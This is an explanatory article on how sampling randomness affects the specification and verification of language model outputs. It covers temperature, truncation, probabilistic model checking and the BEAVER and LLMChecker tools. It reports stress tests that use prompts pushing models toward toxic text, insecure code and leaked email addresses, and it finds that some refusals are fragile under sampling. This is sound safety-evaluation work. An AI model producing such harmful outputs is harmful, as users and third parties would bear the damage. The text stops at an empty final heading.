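# Sampling randomness in the specification and verification of language model outputs

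## Why one prompt gives different outputs, and what can be required of them

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt one fragment of text at a time until the output is complete. At each step, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is, and a second procedure picks one. In most deployed systems this choice is partly random, so the same prompt can yield a correct answer on one run and a faulty one on the next.

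This complicates verification, which means trying to show that a system's output meets a specification (a stated condition on what the system may produce). For example, someone who says that an assistant never deletes a customer's files may mean every possible run, nearly all runs, or the two hundred runs in last week's test. Researchers have represented the same random mechanism in several simplified ways: as known probabilities, as answers supplied from outside, as free choices with no probabilities attached, and as frequencies estimated from repeated runs.

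### From scores to a chosen token

The fragments, called tokens, are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Each step selects one token from this finite list, but the number of possible outputs grows quickly with length. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of twenty tokens.

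At each step the model turns the text so far, its context, into one raw score per token. These scores, or logits, can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate the formula with a customer-service agent that has four candidate tokens, with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125, so the first token has probability 12.182/19.125, or 0.637. Halving the temperature concentrates probability on the first token, and doubling it spreads probability more evenly across the four. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software instead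 takes the highest-scoring token every time, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

Many systems also shorten the list of tokens before drawing from it. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The first three rows below are Hydari and Iqbal's figures, and the last two apply the truncation rules to the same scores.

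| Setting | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

Truncation was originally meant to improve the quality of the text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that text from GPT-2, then a leading model, became incoherent when they sampled from the full distribution and repetitive when they searched for the most probable continuation. They blamed the incoherence on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable but together likely enough to be sampled regularly. They objected to top-k because the number of reasonable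 next words can range from one to hundreds, so no fixed k suits every context. Top-p adapts how many tokens it keeps to the context.

For verification, the zeros in the table matter more than the style. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. Without truncation, the model's support (the set of outputs with probability above zero) therefore contains every finite string of tokens that ends properly, including every such string the specification forbids. Truncation removes some of those strings from the support. Whether "the agent never denies the request" holds in the example above therefore depends on the truncation setting, which the operator may have chosen to improve the prose.

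Customers of commercial models often cannot choose that setting. Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025 told users of Claude Opus 4.1 to specify either temperature or top-p, but not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, temperature, top-p and top-k no longer have any effect in the later Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Claude 5 Sonnet. The provider still runs some decoder, the whole procedure that turns token probabilities into a chosen token, but the customer has no control over which one.

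### The probability of a whole output

A language model of this type produces its output one token at a time and adds each chosen token to the context before computing the next. The probability of a complete output y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The last token yₙ is normally a special end marker, and its probability is included in the product. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that uses this formula to compute bounds on the probability of an acceptable response. There, q is the model's raw distribution at temperature 1. If a deployed system uses another temperature or truncates the distribution, q has to be the distribution after those adjustments, because the tokens are sampled from it. The phrase "sampling distribution" will mean the adjusted probabilities with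 which the deployed model and its decoder together produce each output.

The probability of an exact output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If each token in a 500-token answer has a 99% chance of being chosen, the whole answer has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66%. Almost any long output is therefore improbable as an exact string, so a low probability for one bad string doesn't by itself show that bad outputs are rare. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all strings that violate the specification.

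### Two descriptions of one call

The randomness in the output comes from the short computation that selects each token. The decoder lays the token probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a random number u from that interval, and picks the token whose stretch contains u. If four tokens have probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the third token's stretch runs from 0.30 to 0.60, so u = 0.45 selects it.

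The number u normally comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose outputs behave like random numbers for practical purposes. The generator's starting state determines the entire sequence, and a single number, the seed, usually sets that state. Two programs that start from the same seed and make the same draws in the same order get identical values of u.

Hydari and Iqbal conclude that a model call admits two descriptions. Write S for everything the agent has available at that moment, P(· | S) for the model's token probabilities, D for the decoder and Y for the output. As long as the state of the generator is left open, the output is a draw from a distribution:

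Y ~ D(P(· | S))

Once the generator's state R is fixed as well, along with the model's weights, the context, the decoder and the numerical conditions of the computation, the same call is a function with exactly one value:

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

The tutorial's argument for the second line is an induction over tokens. Suppose two copies of a model have the same context and the same generator state. If the computation is properly controlled, the equal contexts give equal probabilities and the equal states give equal draws, so both copies choose the same token. Each copy appends that token and its generator advances by one step, so the contexts and generator states still match, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. The tutorial includes a script that sets up this situation with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, both sampling with top-k truncation from the same seed. The script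 runs on a CPU rather than a GPU because equal probabilities are harder to secure on the hardware that commercial services use.

The functional description is exact, but it requires information that few outsiders have. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) notes that seeds may come from the clock, processor time or another program, so a faithful deterministic account must specify the particular generator and how it is seeded. Without these details, outsiders use the distribution of outputs or a weaker description, nondeterminism. In computer science, a system is nondeterministic if the same input can lead to different behaviour, and this definition does not assign probabilities to the possibilities. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a work on copyright and generative AI, gives the example of a function that may return a word in any capitalisation. The function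 is nondeterministic as described and becomes stochastic only when each capitalisation has a probability, for instance because a fair coin decides the case of each letter. Language models are stochastic by construction, but a verifier who does not know or trust the probabilities may prefer to treat the models as merely nondeterministic.

Two runs can also differ for reasons other than sampling, and Hydari and Iqbal list several. Serving conditions, such as the hardware, the software version and the other requests in the same batch, can shift the scores slightly before any draw. The agent may assemble a different context because its memory or search results have changed. The surrounding software may time out, retry or parse an output differently. Tools return live data, such as a database row or a web page, that can change between runs. A fixed seed controls none of these factors, and the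 example below leaves them out to study sampling alone.

### An assistant with three actions

Suppose an assistant takes one action per turn, always with the same probabilities:

- ANSWER, with probability 0.6, gives the user a reply and ends the run.
- RETRY, with probability 0.399, discards the attempt and starts again from the same context.
- DELETE, with probability 0.001, removes the user's files, which violates the specification and ends the run.

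For simplicity, each action counts as a single token. The example is invented, but loops like it are common in practice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which presents a small programming language for AI agents, shows a loop that asks a model for code until the code parses, with a limit of five rounds. In the printed run, the model produced a valid factorial function in round three. That loop adds the error message to the conversation, so each attempt starts from a new context and the probabilities can change. In the invented assistant, the probabilities stay the same, which makes the arithmetic easy.

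Assume that the draws are independent. A run that retries n times and then deletes has probability 0.399ⁿ × 0.001, and adding up over all n gives the chance that DELETE ever happens:

0.001 × (1 + 0.399 + 0.399² + …) = 0.001 / (1 − 0.399) = 0.001/0.601 ≈ 0.00166

That is about 0.166%, or exactly 1 run in 601, and the other 600 end in ANSWER. The risk per run is about two thirds higher than the risk per turn because each retry is another turn on which DELETE can occur.

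In the functional description, the seed determines what the same assistant does. Suppose draws below 0.6 mean ANSWER, draws from 0.6 up to 0.999 mean RETRY, and anything higher means DELETE. A seed that produces 0.71, 0.93, 0.22 always leads to two retries and an answer, and one that produces 0.71, 0.9994 always leads to one retry and a deletion. Since a known seed fixes the outcome, the 0.166% chance of deletion only describes what happens across seeds, or across runs whose seed nobody has fixed.

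### Four kinds of requirement

**Every possible run is acceptable.** A run is possible if each finite part of it has probability above zero. "Never DELETE" then means that no possible run contains DELETE. The assistant fails this requirement because the run that deletes on its first turn has probability 0.001. It would still fail if that probability were 10⁻³⁰, because the requirement rules out every bad run that can occur, however improbable.

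Truncation can make "never DELETE" true of every run. With top-p sampling at p = 0.99, the decoder drops DELETE because ANSWER and RETRY already have a combined probability of 0.999. But top-p removes improbable tokens whether or not they are harmful, so DELETE would remain possible under the same setting in a context where it had probability 0.05.

**A result holds almost surely** if it has probability one, which still allows exceptions. The standard example is that a run ends. The chance that the assistant is still running after n turns is 0.399ⁿ, which is about 1% after five turns and 0.01% after ten, and tends to zero. The run therefore ends almost surely, even though one possible run, in which the assistant retries forever, never ends.

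That argument depends on the draws being independent. If a programmer resets the generator to the same seed at each retry, the first draw repeats indefinitely, so any run that begins with RETRY never finishes. Across seeds, 39.9% of runs would never finish, although the probabilities at each turn look the same as before. When no probabilities are available, a proof of termination instead needs a fairness assumption that an option available infinitely often is taken infinitely often.

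Text generation raises the same question about its end marker. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) recounts that some models have parameter settings under which generation stops with probability below one. A model is "tight" when infinite outputs have a total probability of zero. Because there are uncountably many infinite outputs, this total can't be found by adding up their individual probabilities, so the paper defines it using measure theory. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a test that adds up, over all steps, the probability of stopping at each step given that the output has not stopped before. If the sum is infinite, the output ends almost surely. The assistant meets this condition because it adds 0.601 every turn, and so does a system whose chance of stopping falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the chance falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16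 and so on, the sum is finite and half of the runs never end.

The decoder can prevent a run from ending even when the model itself is tight. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020), which studied an older type of network, showed that top-k and top-p may exclude the end marker at every step, and proposed always keeping it in the list of candidate tokens. Most real systems avoid the problem by setting a horizon, a maximum number of tokens or steps. A limit of five turns makes "the run ends" true of every run of the assistant, but about 1% of runs stop without an answer. With a horizon there are finitely many possible runs, each with a probability above zero, so "almost surely" and "in every possible run" are equivalent.

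**A result holds with probability at least p.** The assistant ends in ANSWER with probability 600/601, or 0.9983, which meets a threshold of 0.998 but not one of 0.999. Whether a threshold is met also depends on how many turns are counted. Over one turn, the assistant avoids DELETE with probability exactly 0.999 and meets the 0.999 threshold, but over two turns the probability falls to 0.9986. Wadhwa and colleagues use this kind of requirement to classify a prompt as safe if the probability of an acceptable response is at least a chosen threshold, and as risky otherwise. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express more detailed requirements, combining a probability threshold with conditions on the order of events and the number of steps. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies PCTL to text generation, restricting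 the model to its most likely tokens at each step.

**A requirement can relate two runs or two inputs.** The simplest case is repeatability. Two independent runs of the assistant end in the same action with probability 0.9967, but they go through the same sequence of actions with probability only about 0.43, so a requirement of "the same behaviour" has to specify how much of the behaviour it covers. Inspecting a single run can't show whether a requirement like this is met. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys the formal languages for them, and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) cites earlier work including HyperPCTL, a 2018 logic for the probabilistic case.

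The best-known examples come from security. Suppose the context contains a secret, and a different secret would change the assistant's probabilities to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Under either secret the run ends in ANSWER with probability above 0.998, so both versions pass that threshold. But someone who watches many runs can tell the secrets apart, because the first turn is a RETRY 39.9% of the time in one case and 49.9% in the other. The last action also differs slightly, with deletions in 0.166% of runs against 0.200%. Noninterference rules this out by requiring that inputs that differ only in what an observer may not see lead to the same distribution of what the observer does see. Garby and colleagues prove a "termination-insensitive" version of it for every program in their language, which means that it tolerates differences in how often a run fails to finish.

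### The checker

All these requirements presuppose a way to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. For the assistant, it is enough to search the output for DELETE. Real text requires a checker, a procedure that takes one complete output and returns a verdict. Wadhwa and colleagues allow any checker that is deterministic and always returns a verdict, such as a string match, a program that analyses code, or a trained classifier. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so their proofs hold only relative to the checker they chose.

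The checker must be deterministic because the probability of an acceptable output is the sum of P(y | x) over all outputs y that the checker accepts. If the checker accepts y today and rejects it tomorrow, the set of accepted outputs is undefined, and so is the sum. One could count the checker's random draws as part of the run, but then any claim is about the assistant and the checker together, and the checker's errors may outnumber the assistant's. A checker that reverses the correct verdict 2.8% of the time would report violations in about 2.96% of the assistant's runs, nearly eighteen times the true rate, and "every possible run passes" would be false of any system.

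The 2.8% is a rough measurement from a study of a popular form of checker, a second language model that acts as a judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses, fifty times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. At temperature zero the share fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other, though the second judge still split evenly on one task. The responses were deliberately close in quality, which makes reversals more likely, and their order was shuffled between trials, so some reversals may reflect a preference for whichever response came first. A clear pass-or-fail question should produce fewer reversals. Repeating the judgment and taking the majority helps, and eleven votes were enough, on average, to match the fifty-vote majority 95% of the time, but the outcome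 of a majority vote is still random.

Other measurements of judges' consistency vary widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on one benchmark of conversations gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports 97.3% and 92.3%, also over three runs, for two small models that its researchers ran locally. The more consistent model agreed less well with human raters, and on mathematics its scores had almost no correlation with theirs (0.026). Determinism makes a statement about outputs well defined, but it does not affect whether the checker's verdicts are right.

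*BEAVER* uses "oracle" for the checker that judges outputs, but the word has other meanings elsewhere. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, an oracle stands in for the model: it takes the number of the call and the conversation so far and returns the model's reply. In complexity theory, an oracle is any black box that answers a question in a single step. The unambiguous terms are "checker" for the procedure that judges outputs and "response oracle" for the function that supplies them.

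## Calculating with known token probabilities

A verifier who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance that a run violates the specification. The figure of 1 run in 601 for the assistant was calculated this way, in one line, but only because the assistant has three actions with fixed probabilities. For a real model, the practical difficulty is getting a useful answer from a small part of the full calculation.

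### A Markov chain over prefixes

The usual mathematical model is a discrete-time Markov chain. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state and, for every state s, the probabilities P(s, s′) of moving next to each state s′, which sum to one. States carry labels, such as "contains DELETE", that a specification can refer to. A state that leads only back to itself is terminal. By definition, the probabilities of the next move depend only on the present state.

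A model's next-token probabilities depend on earlier tokens as well as the last one, so the last token alone cannot serve as a state. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the whole context window meets the condition. Verifiers therefore use prefixes as states, where a prefix is the prompt plus everything generated so far. From a prefix s, the chain moves to s followed by token t with the probability of t given s. Only one sequence of moves leads to any given prefix, so the chain is a tree with the prompt at its root. Each path has the probability of the text it spells out.

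The assistant's tree is one long branch of RETRY prefixes, each with two endings, ANSWER and DELETE. Every RETRY prefix has the same probabilities for what follows, so merging them into a single "working" state leaves a chain of three states. Prefixes of real text can rarely be merged this way, because different prefixes almost always lead to different probabilities.

### "Eventually" and "always"

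This section mainly uses two operators of PCTL, the logic of probability thresholds from the previous section. The formula P≥p [F φ] means that, with probability at least p, the run eventually reaches a state where φ holds. The formula P≥p [G φ] means that, with probability at least p, φ holds in every state along the run. A run fails "always not DELETE" exactly when it satisfies "eventually DELETE", so the probabilities of these two properties sum to one.

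A model checker is a program that decides whether such a formula is true of a given chain. It assigns each state s a number x(s), the probability of reaching φ from there. This is 1 if φ already holds in s, and 0 if s is terminal and φ does not hold. For every other state, x(s) is the average of the values of its successors, weighted by their probabilities. On a tree, the program starts at the leaves and works back to the root. In the assistant's three-state chain the working state is among its own successors, which gives an equation to solve:

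x = 0.001 + 0.399x, so x = 0.001/0.601 ≈ 0.00166

This matches the sum in the previous section, so P≥0.998 [G ¬delete] is true of the assistant and the same formula with 0.999 is false.

The formula F φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds at any step, even if later tokens make φ false. Suppose φ means that a text contains more male than female terms. A five-token sentence with more male terms after three tokens but equal numbers at the end still satisfies F φ. To test only the finished sentence, the formula must also specify the step, as in "eventually, the step is 5 and φ holds".

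In principle, that is all a verifier needs, but with vocabulary V and horizon L, the tree has up to |V|ᴸ paths. For a vocabulary of 150,000 and an output of 32 tokens, that is about 4 × 10¹⁶⁵ paths, so every practical method avoids building most of the tree.

### LLMChecker and the discarded probability

Gross and colleagues first measured how concentrated token probabilities are. On 153 prompts from a public collection, the three likeliest tokens of Google's Gemma models held about 90% of the probability on average, while Llama 2 needed a longer list to reach the same share. Their tool, LLMChecker, follows only the likeliest tokens. The user supplies a starting text, a horizon L, a PCTL formula and a function that turns any text into a whole number, such as a sentiment score or a count of gendered words. Two further parameters, α and k, limit the tree. At each prefix, LLMChecker does the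 following:

1. It takes tokens in order of probability until they add up to at least α, or until it has k of them.
2. It adds a state for each of these tokens and computes the user's number for the extended text.
3. It sends all the remaining probability to a terminal state, which stands for every continuation left out.
4. It repeats this for each new prefix until the texts have L new tokens.

LLMChecker then writes out the chain in PRISM, a notation for probabilistic systems, and hands it to Storm, a general-purpose model checker.

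The customer-service agent from the previous section had four candidate tokens with probabilities 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With α = 0.9 and a large k, LLMChecker keeps the first three and sends the remaining probability of 0.019 to the terminal state. With k = 2, it keeps the first two and sends 0.161 there. Unlike top-k and top-p truncation, LLMChecker does not rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so a path in the reduced tree has the same probability as in the full tree.

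An "eventually" query on the reduced tree counts only the runs that reach φ without leaving the tree. If the terminal state does not itself count as φ, the result is a lower bound on the true probability, which can be higher by up to the total discarded mass. For the assistant, with α = 0.95, LLMChecker would keep ANSWER and RETRY, which together hold 0.999, and send DELETE to the terminal state. Storm would then return exactly zero for "eventually DELETE", although the true value is 0.00166. Gross and colleagues suggest that a probability of zero can verify that a model shows no bias within the bounded process, but the unbounded model may still show the bias with any probability up to the discarded mass.

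For "always" queries, the answer is again a lower bound if the terminal state counts as a failure, and an upper bound if it counts as a success. In the first case, the answer cannot exceed the probability mass that stays in the tree.

If LLMChecker reaches the threshold α at every prefix, each step keeps at least a share α of the probability mass kept by the previous step, so at least αᴸ remains in the tree after L steps. For α = 0.9 and five tokens, this lower bound is 0.59. Even with α = 0.99, it falls to 0.0066 after 500 tokens. The bound holds only if the cap k never takes effect before the threshold is reached. In the example above, k = 2 kept 0.839 of the mass at a single step, below the threshold of 0.9. If k is small, a single flat distribution with hundreds of plausible next words can reduce the remaining mass to almost nothing.

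The table gives some of Gross and colleagues' results at temperature 1. The last column is αᴸ, the mass that the tree is guaranteed to retain if k never takes effect.

| Model and query | α | k | L | Result | αᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, "The player won because" eventually leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 0.0365 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B, same text eventually leans female | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 0.0030 | 0.33 |
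| Gemma-2B, close match to *Lolita* after its opening words | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-7B, same query | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2B, "Our story" always stays above a readability score | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 0.0158 | 0.006 |

These numbers are useful as lower bounds. For example, Gemma-7B reproduces the novel's next few words at least a third of the time. Comparisons between rows are less reliable. Up to 67% of Mistral's probability may have gone to the terminal state, and the gap between male and female is about three percentage points, so the result does not establish which gender the full model favors. Gemma-2B's true rate of copying could be as high as 0.47, above the figure for Gemma-7B. In the readability query, a model with more concentrated probabilities could score higher simply because more of its runs stay in the tree.

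The paper includes a direct test of the cap. For Gemma-2B and a horizon of two tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the result from 0.004 to 0.005, while the number of states grew from 499 to 9,637. This suggests that the cap has little effect on the result over two tokens, but the test used only one model and one starting text. The computation grows quickly with longer horizons. The male-leaning query for Mistral covered five tokens of text, produced 255,085 states and took more than thirteen hours.

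The method is better suited to narrow tasks. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, applied the same kind of chain to a version of GPT-2 that plans manufacturing processes. The model scored 100% on its test set, but the chain let them calculate the probability that sampling would produce constraint-violating plans that greedy decoding never shows. They also combined the verdicts for individual inputs into a curve showing how much of the input population meets a requirement, and used it to find the smallest share of the training data at which an ordering rule held throughout.

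Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, found a similar gap in general-purpose chat models. Their procedure, bounded continuation analysis, keeps the α and k rule but expands all prefixes of the same length together, so the number of successive rounds of model calls grows with L instead of with the size of the tree. On 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, none of four open models gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding, so a test based only on the greedy answer would score all four the same. The harmful mass in their bounded trees was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

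If the judge labelled the continuations correctly, the 0.211 is strong evidence that Mistral's refusals are fragile under sampling. The small values are weaker evidence that refusals are robust. The study's reported settings, α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, allow at most 256 continuations of eight tokens each. If the cap of two tokens per step never took effect, the tree would retain at least 92% of the probability, but if the two most likely tokens together held only 0.8 at every step, it would retain 17%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee fails when the cap takes effect before α is reached. A value of 0.002 therefore doesn't rule out a larger harmful share among the discarded branches. The labels may also be wrong, because the judge, itself a language model, had to decide from eight tokens whether an answer was going to be harmful.

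### BEAVER: an interval instead of a single number

Discarding probability is less of a problem if the result shows how much was discarded. BEAVER, designed by Wadhwa and colleagues, does this by returning a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an acceptable response. Any part of the tree that it has not examined widens the gap between the bounds.

BEAVER stores what it has explored in a token trie, a tree whose branches are labelled with tokens and their probabilities. The leaves form the frontier, which has three parts: finished responses the checker has accepted, finished responses it has rejected, and unresolved leaves. An unresolved leaf is either an unfinished prefix or a finished response the checker has not yet judged. Initially the trie contains only the empty response, with probability 1. BEAVER then repeats two steps.

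1. It selects the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If that leaf is a finished response, the checker classifies it. If it is an unfinished prefix, BEAVER runs the model on it once (a "forward pass") and adds a leaf for every possible next token.

At any moment, the bounds are

lower bound = mass of accepted responses

upper bound = 1 − mass of rejected responses

and the difference between them is the mass of the unresolved leaves.

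The true probability lies between these bounds at every step. Every possible response is either a leaf or extends exactly one unfinished leaf, so no response is missed or counted twice. Expanding a leaf replaces it with children whose probabilities add up to its own, which changes neither bound. Classifying a response either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper bound by that response's probability. The interval therefore never widens, and the user can stop at any time with a valid result. If the model had some chance of never ending its output, the bounds would remain valid, but the gap between them could not shrink below that probability.

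Suppose the checker classifies each finished run of the assistant against the requirement "no DELETE" as soon as the run appears. The first expansion yields ANSWER (0.6, accepted), DELETE (0.001, rejected) and RETRY (0.399, unresolved), so the probability of an acceptable run lies in [0.6, 0.999]. Expanding RETRY adds 0.399 × 0.6 = 0.2394 to the accepted mass and 0.399 × 0.001 = 0.000399 to the rejected mass.

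| Expansions | Lower bound | Upper bound | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | 0.9990 | 0.3990 |
| 2 | 0.8394 | 0.9986 | 0.1592 |
| 3 | 0.9349 | 0.9984 | 0.0635 |
| 4 | 0.9730 | 0.9984 | 0.0253 |
| 9 | 0.9981 | 0.9983 | 0.0003 |

Both bounds approach 600/601, or 0.99834. Two expansions are enough to refute the claim that at least 99.9% of runs are free of deletions, because they lower the upper bound to 0.9986. Proving the weaker claim of 99.8% takes nine expansions, because the lower bound has to exceed 0.998.

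In BEAVER's basic form, finished responses go into the same queue as unfinished prefixes, ordered by probability. The user sets a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops once no unresolved leaf has a probability above ε. With ε = 0.001, it would expand eight of the assistant's prefixes and stop with the interval [0.9967, 1]. DELETE would never reach the checker, because its probability is exactly 0.001, which is not above the tolerance. The interval is still correct, but it does not show whether deletion can happen at all.

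Early checking avoids this for some specifications. If no later token can repair a violation, BEAVER can run the checker on unfinished prefixes and reject every continuation of a bad prefix at once. "No DELETE" has this property, but "the output is valid code" does not, because almost every program is invalid until its last bracket. Wadhwa and colleagues show the effect on an invented model that writes shell commands, with a checker that rejects any command containing one of a few dangerous strings. After eight forward passes at a tolerance of 0.08, the interval without early checking is [0.58, 0.91]. With early checking, the upper bound would be 0.83, low enough to show that the model misses a threshold of 0.9. In the abstract of an earlier version, Wadhwa and colleagues limited BEAVER to specifications that allow early checking and reported different headline results, so figures from the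 two versions are not interchangeable.

### The optimality claim

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER, by expanding the most probable leaf first, reaches any tolerance in the fewest forward passes possible for a verifier that starts from an empty trie and expands one prefix per pass. A prefix never becomes more probable as it grows, so if its probability is above the tolerance, so is the probability of every shorter prefix that leads to it. Every verifier of this kind has to expand all the unfinished prefixes above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

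The theorem concerns the largest unresolved leaf and doesn't guarantee the narrowest interval for a given effort or the fastest verdict on a particular prompt. A search that goes straight to a likely violation could refute a threshold sooner. In the BEAVER paper's own comparison, a rule that favours branches where violations have already been found changed the number of prompts certified risky by at most two and used 1.3 to 1.7 times as many passes. On code written by one model, though, this rule certified 73 prompts as safe, against BEAVER's 54, because it resolved leaves that BEAVER leaves unresolved by design.

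Even with this rule, a full vocabulary is too large to expand. The implementation keeps at most 500 tokens per expansion, within the top 99% of probability, and limits the frontier to 10,000 leaves. It adds the probability of everything it drops to the upper bound, because any dropped continuation might be acceptable. This keeps the interval valid in cases where LLMChecker's single number would be ambiguous. The average dropped probability ranged from 0.0015 to 0.024 across tasks.

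### What BEAVER found

The experiments covered five open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and three kinds of failure: revealing an email address from a leaked corpus, completing a C or C++ program with code that a rule-based detector flags as insecure, and writing text that the Detoxify classifier scores as toxic. Each task used 300 prompts whose system instructions pushed the model to misbehave, so the failure rates are poor estimates of those in ordinary use. The team called a prompt "risky" if the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9, "safe" if the lower bound was at least 0.9, and "open" otherwise.

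The baseline also computes sound bounds, but by sampling whole responses. It adds the exact probability of each distinct response to the lower bound or subtracts it from the upper bound.

| Task | Maximum tokens | Tolerance | Budget per prompt (passes) | Prompts certified risky, BEAVER relative to baseline | Passes used by baseline relative to BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked addresses | 16 | 0.01 | 500 | about equal | 13 times |
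| Insecure code | 32 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Toxic text | 32 | 0.001 | 2,500 | 7.6 times | 4.4 times |

The paper's figure of "up to 7.6 times" more risky prompts thus comes from the toxicity task alone. The difference between tasks makes sense because an email address is short and a few candidates hold most of the probability, so random sampling soon finds them all. Toxic replies come in many wordings, each improbable, and each sample removes only one exact string from the upper bound. BEAVER tests toxicity after every token and can reject a toxic opening together with all its continuations, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The baseline also differs from what most people mean by testing on samples. An ordinary confidence interval from repeated runs would settle many of these prompts quickly, with a small chance of being wrong.

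The verdicts differ a lot between models and tasks. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 281 of 300 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B and 54 for Qwen3-4B. On insecure code, the counts were close, at 117 and 103 respectively. Many prompts remained open, including 143 of the 300 code prompts for Qwen3-4B. A smaller tolerance leaves fewer prompts open, but each tenfold reduction requires five to seven times as many passes. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 on the code task lowered the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of passes from about 220 to over 6,100. At the standard settings, a prompt takes about two minutes.

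An output limit of 32 tokens is short for any current model, especially one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues handled two such models by sampling the reasoning and applying the calculation only to the answer that followed. They drew 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts per task. On the code task, some of the reasoning texts contained a draft that passed the checker. The final answer was still certified risky after 22% of these texts in one model and 49% in the other. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line and the answer included it, so the models were not reversing a safe decision. The result is guaranteed for each answer given its reasoning, but its accuracy across possible reasoning texts depends on the sample.

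### A bound from one side

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) computes only a lower bound on the probability of harm. The method assumes that once a response is harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. The algorithm builds part of the tree, using a heuristic to choose where to search, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful prefixes it finds. A poor heuristic gives a smaller but still valid bound, because harm elsewhere in the tree can only add to the total. For the assistant, the bound would be 0.001 after one expansion and 0.001399 after two, rising towards 0.00166. These values equal 1 minus BEAVER's upper bounds. The method has no equivalent of BEAVER's lower bound on acceptable responses, so it can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe.

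The tree search is most useful for very rare events. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, on small models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4, random sampling found no harmful responses, so the lower end of its confidence interval was zero. The tree search found some in nearly every setting, with lower bounds on their probability from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Any lower bound above zero shows that a model fails the requirement that every possible run be acceptable. But a bound of 10⁻³⁴ can't show whether a model meets a threshold of 99.9% acceptable runs, because the true probability of a harmful response could be anywhere above that bound, and sampling in the same setting excluded only values above about 0.26.

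Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts per task, giving each the same budget. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 8 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 47 for Gemma-3-12B, while the one-sided method certified 6 and 20. On code, BEAVER certified 19 and 18, and the one-sided method certified 12 and 13. Wadhwa and colleagues implemented the one-sided method themselves. They also tested whether violations exceed 10%, whereas Nazeri and colleagues set out to detect far rarer violations.

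### What the calculation requires

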